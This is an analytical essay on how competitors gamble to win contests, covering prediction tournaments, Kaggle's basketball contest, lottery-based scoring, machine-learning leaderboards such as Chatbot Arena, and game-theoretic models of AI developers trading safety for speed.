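A forecaster can also benefit from variance without intending to. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 honest entrants. Their typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, where an error of 0.1 means reporting 0.4 or 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5. In two-person contests, an entrant with an error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of simulations. Yet the winner of the full contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate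 entrant, and the most accurate entrants never won.

This happens because the best entrants make almost the same predictions and get almost the same score, while the scores of less accurate entrants scatter around theirs. If all 100 events have a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 75. A rival who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 74, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Against twenty such rivals, the perfect forecaster loses to at least one about 95% of the time. A research sponsor gains from many scattered entries because the best of them really is better, but here the best score mostly reflects luck.

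The result depends on how accurate the entrants are overall. When Aldous raised all the errors by 0.05 or more, accurate entrants became more likely to win than inaccurate ones, though many winners still ranked well below the most accurate entrants. He also assumed errors were independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. The superforecasters remained accurate in later years, which suggests their scores were not all luck.

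### Picking upsets

Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science contests, has held a contest on the American college basketball championship since 2014. Before the first game, entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams. For years Kaggle scored the forecasts by log loss, a proper scoring rule with a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the entrant gave to the actual result. The penalty is 0.7 for giving the winner a 50% chance, 4.6 for giving it a 1% chance, and nearly unlimited for giving it no chance.

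If an underdog with a 20% chance wins, an entrant who forecast 20% receives a penalty of 1.61, while one who forecast 100% receives none. Averaged over the 63 games that counted, the difference is 0.026. Arfa (2015) finished 79th of 341 that year, with an average penalty of 0.480 against the winner's 0.439. Two successful picks of this kind would have closed the gap. A single failure would have ruined the entry, but 79th place won no prize anyway. Arfa advised later entrants to "Gamble more" and reported that most teams at both the top and the bottom had done so.

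Lopez, one of the contest's first winners, describes it in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*. He estimated that forecasting a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised his team's chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. He and his partner decided against such picks, but they submitted the two entries the contest allowed. The entries differed only in the final, where one forecast a certain win for whichever team came from one half of the draw and the other forecast a certain win for its opponent. He estimated that this roughly doubled their chance of winning.

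A rival took the idea further in 2014 by submitting several entries under different names, each predicting a different upset. One entry predicted Mercer's victory over Duke, which put him ahead of Lopez until Kaggle disqualified him. A team called BAYZ, which also picked upsets, came third in 2016, but by Lopez's account it finished near the bottom in each of the next two years.

The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, used a program to decide which risks to take. He modelled the games and the forecasts his rivals were likely to submit, simulated the contest 10,000 times and searched for the entries most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. In an interview quoted in *Wisdom of week 20* (2017), he put his chance of a top-five finish at 15% with his honest forecasts and 25% with two optimised entries. Part of that gain must have come from the second entry. Like the old Go programs,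 his program distorted its forecasts because its objective was to win.

Entrants in this contest submit all their forecasts before the first game, so nobody is behind when choosing them. The gambling is therefore closer to the case in which few places win prizes than to a trailing competitor's attempt to catch up. The evidence is mostly entrants' own accounts, and it doesn't show how many of the others gambled. But entrants discussed it openly. Net Prophet's blog post *Scoring the Kaggle Contest* (2016) recommended gambling on some games to anyone who wanted to win money, and called this a sign that the contest was broken.

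Kaggle later changed the scoring rule. The 2026 contest used the Brier score and covered the men's and women's games together, according to qrytics' student guide *Kaggle Competition*. More games reduce the role of luck, but LaRock (2026) reports in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* that the contest had also grown to 3,485 entries, and winning against a larger field takes a better score.

The Brier score doesn't remove the reason to gamble. An entrant who gives a 20% underdog a 100% chance of winning gains 0.64 on a rival who forecasts 20% if the underdog wins, and loses 0.96 if it doesn't. Under log loss a single wrong pick could end an entry's chances, but under the Brier score an entrant can recover from one. Lopez had proposed that entrants predict the winning margin instead. Someone who expects a team to win by 20 points would then have no obvious upset to bet on.

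### A lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot always be strictly the best policy if the reports and results alone determine the winner. There are only a few possible winners but endlessly many possible reports, so some dishonest reports will do just as well as honest ones. They therefore let chance decide. For a single event with n forecasters, each forecaster wins with probability

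1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Suppose Anna thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening and Ben reports 90%. If the highest score wins, she expects to win 30% of the time with an honest report and 70% of the time by reporting more than 90%. In the lottery, her chance of winning rises linearly with her score, so the report with the best expected score also gives her the best chance of the prize. An honest report gives her a 46% chance if the event happens and 66% if it doesn't, or 52% overall, while reporting 100% would give her 47.5%.

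However, the lottery often picks the wrong person. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 has at most a 2% chance. If there are many events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose one forecaster is right about everything and 99 are wrong about everything. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has won two lotteries on average and each of the others about one, but there is a more than 80% chance that at least one of the 99 has won four or more.

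Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events this method needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They propose a different draw, held once at the end, in which each forecaster's chance is proportional to

exp(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. When η is small, a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on any one event, so straying far from an honest report always does worse. The table uses their formulas to show how many events are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a winner whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best.

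| Rule | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| A lottery for each event | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| One weighted draw at the end | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need far fewer events. But the standard is also lenient, since all 300 entrants in Aldous's simulation would meet it. The weighted draw scales much better than the event lotteries as the field grows, but it is of little use in a contest with 100 questions. With η = 0.0025, the value used for the table, no forecaster gains by reporting a probability more than 0.01 away from their own belief. But a forecaster who leads a rival by 5 points is only about 1% more likely to win than that rival.

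In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method. They think one reason is that organisers don't want the winner to be decided by chance. They propose grading each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, instead of against what happened. Under this scoring, someone who reported 6% for an event with a 5% chance would lose few points even if the event happened.

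In two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions, the new scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than the usual scores did. Data from these contests cannot show whether people would have reported more honestly under the new rule. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, under certain assumptions, only when the organiser can grade forecasts against the true probabilities.

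## Machine-learning leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models or entrants by their score on a shared test. The test may be a fixed set of problems, as in most Kaggle contests. Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks language models by votes instead. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Some contests and leaderboards allow more than one entry. Entrants in Kaggle's basketball contest could submit two sets of forecasts, and on some leaderboards an AI company can enter dozens of models and choose which result to make public.

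### What a high rank earns

Most language-model leaderboards offer no prize money, so the reward is whatever attention, customers and funding a high rank attracts. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues write that organisations use rankings to choose models and funding bodies use them to assess progress. Companies also advertise their ranks, but the business a high rank brings is harder to measure.

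Model usage can be very concentrated. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. According to *State of AI* (2026), two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled over half of OpenRouter's traffic for open models, which anyone can download, in late 2024. A year later, no open model had more than a quarter of that traffic, and five to seven models shared most of it. A leading position can also disappear quickly. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's share of open-model usage fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

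These figures don't show that rank brings customers, since a good model would attract both votes and customers anyway. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), eight computer scientists all said they distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. Colleagues influenced their choice of model more than leaderboards did. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that demand for open models is sharply unequal, but also that some customers keep using old versions after new ones appear.

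The market for AI assistants is not winner-take-all either. A study described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) found that every major release over two years enlarged the total market. A high rank may therefore be valuable, but lower ranks may be worth having too. Comparable evidence on funding seems to be lacking.

### Three ways to climb

A developer who wants a higher rank can try a riskier method, such as an untested way of training that might produce a much better or much worse model. Anna takes this kind of gamble when she is behind. The developer can also enter many variants and publish only the best score, or fit a model to the test, for example by training it on similar questions.

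Any of these can move a model from tenth place to second, so a sudden jump doesn't show that the developer gambled. Further testing can help tell these causes apart.

| Reason for the high score | New questions of the same kind | A different kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| A riskier method that worked | Advantage remains | Advantage usually remains |
| The luckiest of several equal variants | Advantage disappears | Advantage disappears |
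| Fitting to the particular questions | Advantage disappears | Advantage disappears |
| Fitting to the kind of question or the judges' taste | Advantage remains | Advantage shrinks or disappears |

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, audits Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected answers from unnamed models on the site and asked the models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Including the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta had 43. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

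The counts are approximate because a model can give the wrong answer about who made it. Meta was also about to release its Llama 4 models, so it may have been testing more than usual. The researchers entered several models from Cohere, another developer, for their experiments, so they were not entirely outsiders.

On Chatbot Arena, a developer could see the private scores of several variants of a model, release the one that scored best and withdraw the others. The site published only the released model's score.

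### The best of ten equal models

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from contests between pairs. A model that is D points stronger than another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of the time, so measuring small differences takes many votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that the score of a model with n votes against equal opponents has a standard deviation of about 347/√n. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

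Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, each with a true score of 1,200, and each receives 3,000 votes. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 1,210. The developer releases the highest-scoring copy and withdraws the rest. A rival enters one model with a true score of 1,205. The developer would rank above the rival 29% of the time with one copy and 74% of the time with ten.

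The right to withdraw a variant is a free option, because the public never sees a low score, while a high score counts in full. The developer therefore gains from anything that makes the variants' scores vary more. The table shows ten variants that average 1,200 but may differ in true quality.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected published score | Points due to real quality | Points due to luck |
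|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 1,209.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 1,218.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1,232.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

As with bold entries in an innovation contest, a wider spread can raise the best score even if it lowers the average. If the variants in the last row averaged 1,190, the best would still score about 1,222.

New votes shrink the part of a model's advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from quality. If the luckiest of the identical copies receives another 3,000 votes after its release, its expected advantage falls from 9.8 points to 4.9. After 27,000 new votes it is about 1 point.

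### How much private testing helps

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with testing one. A summary elsewhere in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which doesn't match the simulation's details. The 50-point figure implies that the variants' measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, most of it from real differences in quality.

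LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and calculates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, which new votes then remove. For identical variants, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. The exact expected best of 50 draws gives 14.3. The two sides therefore roughly agree about how many points luck adds, but disagree about how much the variants differ.

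Singh and colleagues also entered real models. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this error by choosing the copy that scored higher by chance. Two pairs are too few to show how widely variants usually differ.

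LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best one. The calculations for ten variants support the first claim if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters. But a rival who enters only once can't use Arena to choose among variants. LMArena says that a policy published in March 2024 lets every developer test as many variants as the site can handle, and that big companies test more because they build more models.

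Private testing can also help a developer fit models to the test, because each variant collects users' questions. Singh and colleagues found that three variants gave them 19.4% of the questions, while one gave them 5.9%. When they trained models with different proportions of Arena data, the data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but did not improve scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model instead of people as the judge. Singh and colleagues replied that ArenaHard results closely track those on Chatbot Arena. Their experiment shows that training on Arena data can help with Arena-style questions, but it did not measure how much any company gained.

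### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, according to Willison, a software developer and blogger. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta released a different version to the public.

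In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena then ranked the released version, which placed well behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

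Meta therefore fitted a model to the voters' taste. It also had many variants to choose from. In the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues describe a developer that tested 27 variants before releasing one that ranked second. But the public record doesn't show how the other variants scored, or whether Meta chose the experimental version because it had scored best.

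Whether Meta was behind depends on which competitors it is compared with. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, ranks the released model 15th of 101 on a general capability index at the time of its release, so Meta was behind the leading developers overall. Among open models, however, Meta's share of usage had been at its peak only three months earlier, while DeepSeek was taking customers from everyone. A company in either position might want a high rank. Google was in first place and tested the second-largest number of variants, so the practice was not limited to developers who were behind.

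### How Arena's rules changed

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* added a public list of retired models from June 2025 and a promise to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July.

Under rules published in September 2025, LMArena marked the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model had "enough fresh votes". The rules also covered developers with fewer than ten variants, but no longer specified the number of votes.

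Arena's current rules, published in April 2026, allow a developer to give the public access to a model on the site before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is the same one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. A rule like this would have applied to Llama 4 if Meta had offered its experimental version in this way. Developers can't stop a test of a model that is already public.

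Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and don't require anyone to publish it. Arena now tells users that the testing gives them a chance to influence which models companies release. New votes should eventually remove the advantage of a lucky score, but a developer can still choose the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

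### Kaggle's hidden leaderboard

Kaggle deals with repeated submissions by splitting its test data. During a contest, a public leaderboard shows each entrant's best score on one part. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the contest ends, when they determine the final ranking. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), someone who leads the public ranking for a month could in theory finish last.

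An entrant can raise their score on a leaderboard's public test without doing any better on the hidden one. Suppose the public test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the entrant knows none of the answers. A file of random guesses gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the best of 100 such files gets about 54%. The entrant can do better by reversing every answer in the files that scored below 50%, then submitting the majority answer to each question across all 100 files. This gets about 60% of the public questions right, but still only 50% of the hidden ones.

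Organisers have tried to prevent this by limiting how often people can submit and by rounding the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, called such measures poorly understood and proposed a rule under which an entrant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the previous best stays on the leaderboard. In the example, even with no margin, only about five of the 100 random files would set a new record. The entrant would learn little about the other 95, so they would not know which to reverse. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder keeps scores accurate even when people adapt their entries to earlier results, and report that it also worked well with submissions from a Kaggle contest.

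Entrants can still learn something whenever their score improves. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses this information, and proposes a variant of the Ladder that shows an estimate from randomly resampled data instead of the actual score. Entrants can also open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs test data roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. To halve the error, an organiser needs about eight times as much data.

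Some entrants fit their models to the public test. In a Kaggle contest to detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The eventual winner's position was secure, however, and eighth was still a strong result among nearly 2,000 participants.

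Fitting to the test seems to be less common than these examples suggest. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) analysed Kaggle contests and found little evidence of it on a large scale, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). They attributed most disappointing results on new data to differences between the data sets. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a document-search leaderboard. On 45 hidden queries, the public leader would be expected to rank third or fourth, depending on the measure. With so few queries, some of that drop could be due to chance.

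### Do trailing developers take more risk?

No study appears to have tested directly whether leaderboard entrants who are behind choose higher-variance strategies than leaders. The closest evidence, from Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), concerns catching up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* used data from Arena and OpenRouter and found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged. They still kept their particular strengths, the top of the ranking became more crowded, and users spread their requests among more developers.

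Developers may catch up by copying a method that already works, which is usually safer than trying a new one. Part of the improvement could also come from chance. A developer whose model had an unlucky score in mathematics would tend to score higher next time without any extra work, just as a fund's volatility tends to return to normal.

If developers want to win as many comparisons as possible, as Raman and colleagues assume, then in theory a developer whose model is far behind has a reason to gamble. The model already wins few comparisons, so the developer has little to lose, like the trailing firm in Anderson and Cabral's research race. But in Raman and colleagues' analysis, investment produces a definite level of ability, so developers cannot choose between safer and riskier investments.

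Private testing on Chatbot Arena is also a poor test of whether companies that are behind take more risks. The number of variants a company tests depends on its size and release schedule, and a large number doesn't mean that the company tried risky methods.

Kaggle would be a good place to study risk-taking by competitors who are behind, because its public leaderboard shows entrants an interim rank before hidden scores decide the contest. Researchers could compare how much entrants change their entries when they are ahead and when they are behind, and how widely their hidden scores vary in each case. They would need to compare entrants of similar ability, since weaker ones have more room for improvement and may change their methods more for that reason alone.

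### AI agents in a trading contest

Researchers can also tell AI agents their rank and observe how much risk they take. In its Alpha Arena contest, the laboratory nof1 has each language model trade from its own account in open financial markets and ranks the models by their returns. Four of the six models lost money in the first season, which ended in November 2025, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The next season consisted of four competitions over two weeks. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner made money in all four, with an average gain of 12%.

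One of the four competitions reportedly showed each model its own rank. This is unconfirmed, and the reported results would not show its effect anyway, because they give profits rather than changes in risk. A single competition also provides far too little evidence. If 50% of leading models and 70% of trailing ones raised their risk, a researcher would need about 93 observations of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six models in each competition and half of them behind, that takes about 31 competitions, and possibly more, because models trading in the same market may all react to the same news.

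A model's instructions also matter, because rank is relevant to a model told to finish first but not to one told to make as much money as possible. If models took more risk after learning that they were behind, researchers would need to know which objective the models had been given. The Go programs that gambled when they were losing had an objective that counted only wins.

### Making leaderboards harder to exploit

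Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena prohibit developers from withdrawing scores and publish the results of every variant. Readers could then see that the top score was the best of ten. They also want a public limit on the number of variants per developer. With a limit of three, the luckiest of three identical copies would have an expected advantage of 5.4 points after 3,000 votes each, compared with 9.8 for the luckiest of ten. A limit on each model type would be easier to evade than one on each company. Neither limit would stop a company from choosing among many variants in its own tests.

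Scoring models only on votes cast after release would remove the advantage of a lucky private score. It would not correct for models designed to please voters, since new voters may have the same tastes, and the organiser needs a different kind of test for that.

Organisers also need to correct for luck when every developer enters only once, because the top model's score is still likely to have been lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate this luck by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the test's tasks and ranking all the models on each sample. They then measure how much higher each sample's winner scores on that sample than on the full test, and adjust for the samples being smaller than the test.

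Xu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 models. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, which the method lowered to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

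Adding tasks also reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. Cutting a 0.9-point overstatement to 0.3 points takes nine times as many tasks (4,500 instead of 500).

A leaderboard can also avoid declaring a single winner when the evidence can't identify one. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top tier of SWE-bench Verified because their likely ranks overlapped. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, based on the uncertainty in all the models' scores. This caution is needed because, as The Decoder reports in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first.

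Tiers could also reduce the incentive to gamble, because a developer in the top group gains less from a lucky jump to first place. A developer just below the group would still have a reason to gamble to get into it. This depends on customers and journalists paying attention to the ranges, and Arena still sorts its models by exact position.

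## AI developers racing each other

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies compete to build the most capable AI models. A company that is behind can try to catch up by spending less on safety. It might test a model for two weeks instead of eight, or train a stronger one before anyone knows how to control it. The company would bear only part of the loss from a serious accident, which could also harm its rivals, its customers and people outside the race.

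### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

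A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Ben's team has a capability 0.3 higher than Anna's, that both know this, and that enmity is 0.5. If Ben chooses a safety of 0.8, Anna can overtake him by choosing just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to her, while letting Ben win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so she chooses the lower safety and wins. If Ben chooses 0.6, she has to go below 0.3 to beat him. Winning is then worth less than 0.3 to her, and letting him win is worth 0.3, so she has no reason to try. The highest safety Ben can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.6, and the race ends in disaster 40% of the time.

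In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is

s = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety of only 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows full precautions. Anna never wins this race, so her own carelessness harms nobody. Ben runs the risk because she could overtake a more careful leader.

In Chen and colleagues' model of several rivals, a leader with a small lead also took risks, but because one of the rivals might get lucky. Skimping on safety also differs from adding variance, because it raises a team's score for certain, as extra effort does in Lazear and Rosen's model. The risk comes after the race, when the winner's AI may turn out to be unsafe.

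### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners. On average, the most capable of n teams leads the second by μ/(n + 1). If μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader of a more crowded race can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

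They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. In the last case every team chooses the same safety. Cutting it by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and each extra win is worth e·s. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. These balance when

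s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. The term 1/μ measures how common near ties are, as g(0) does in Lazear and Rosen's contest.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
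| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually doesn't either, but it can when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the most risk and the strongest team wins, so the winner can be careless only if every team is weak. This becomes less likely as teams are added. With μ = 10 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

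Information is dangerous in this model because some teams learn from it that they have a reason to cut corners. A team that doesn't know its capability has to choose one level of safety for all cases, whereas a team that knows it is weak chooses a lower level. A leader that sees a close rival also has to choose a lower level. Full information can be more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer if capability matters little and enmity is low.

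### When a trailer gambles

Teams in that model choose their safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

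A simplified version shows when a trailer gambles. Suppose the leader is sure to win if the trailer waits. If the trailer deploys an untested system, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. If a disaster is a loss of 1 for each of them, and an enmity of 0.3 makes a rival's win a loss of 0.3, the trailer loses 0.30 by waiting and 0.25 on average by gambling, so it gambles. This raises the leader's average loss from zero to 0.22, but the trailer ignores that loss and any harm to other countries.

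If the trailing developer is so far behind that the same gamble has only a 5% chance of winning, its choice depends on its enmity. With an enmity of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.36 from gambling and 0.30 from waiting, so the developer waits. With an enmity of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.78 from gambling and 0.80 from waiting, so it gambles.

Closing the gap between developers can therefore make a disaster more or less likely. A developer that catches up can get the same performance from a system it understands better, perhaps with a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. This makes everyone safer if the developer would have deployed the riskier system anyway, but it gives a developer that would have waited a reason to deploy. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, those far behind give up, and those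 a little behind know they can win only by cutting a corner. Similarly, weightlifters took the most risk when they were in sixth place, not last.

Safety research can increase the risk of disaster for a related reason. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, the trailer prefers to wait, so the system poses no risk. If researchers cut the chance of disaster to 10%, the trailer deploys the system and the risk rises from zero to 10%. Only a larger improvement, say to 1%, leaves the world nearly as safe as before.

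This is not a general argument for helping trailers. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap, since lower enmity never raises the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another option, in which a leader shares some discoveries with a trailer that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap.

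### Races in which firms can slow down

Recent models let companies change speed as they watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the risk is low, but racing forever is not an equilibrium if the risk is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or holding back can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

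One of their examples shows why firms might get stuck racing. By their formulas, two level firms earn 0.40 each if both keep to the safe pace and about 0.345 each if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340, so it races too.

In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailer always develops at full speed. The leader may pause until either the threshold or the rival catches up, but if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. The trailer has a reason to hurry even while the leader waits, because a slower trailer would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

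Transparency helps sustain informal agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If companies keep new AI systems private for a while before release, one that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability made races more dangerous, but they studied a race with a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh study information about conduct, which lets a company respond when its rival stops cooperating.

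An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can stop but never restart. It begins with remarks made in January 2026 by the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that but thought it would be very hard to enforce. In the model, if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

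Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of sharing the loss. A catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory considers only its own. In his main example, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Removing the contest for the prize before removing the effect of the shared loss eliminates over 90% of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

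These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The qualitative results are more useful. A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

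The data supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

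The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice much better than the player's position in the race did. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply rose by more than 80%. Players therefore seem to have matched each other's risks more reliably than they gambled to catch up. Only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when others share the loss.

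### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

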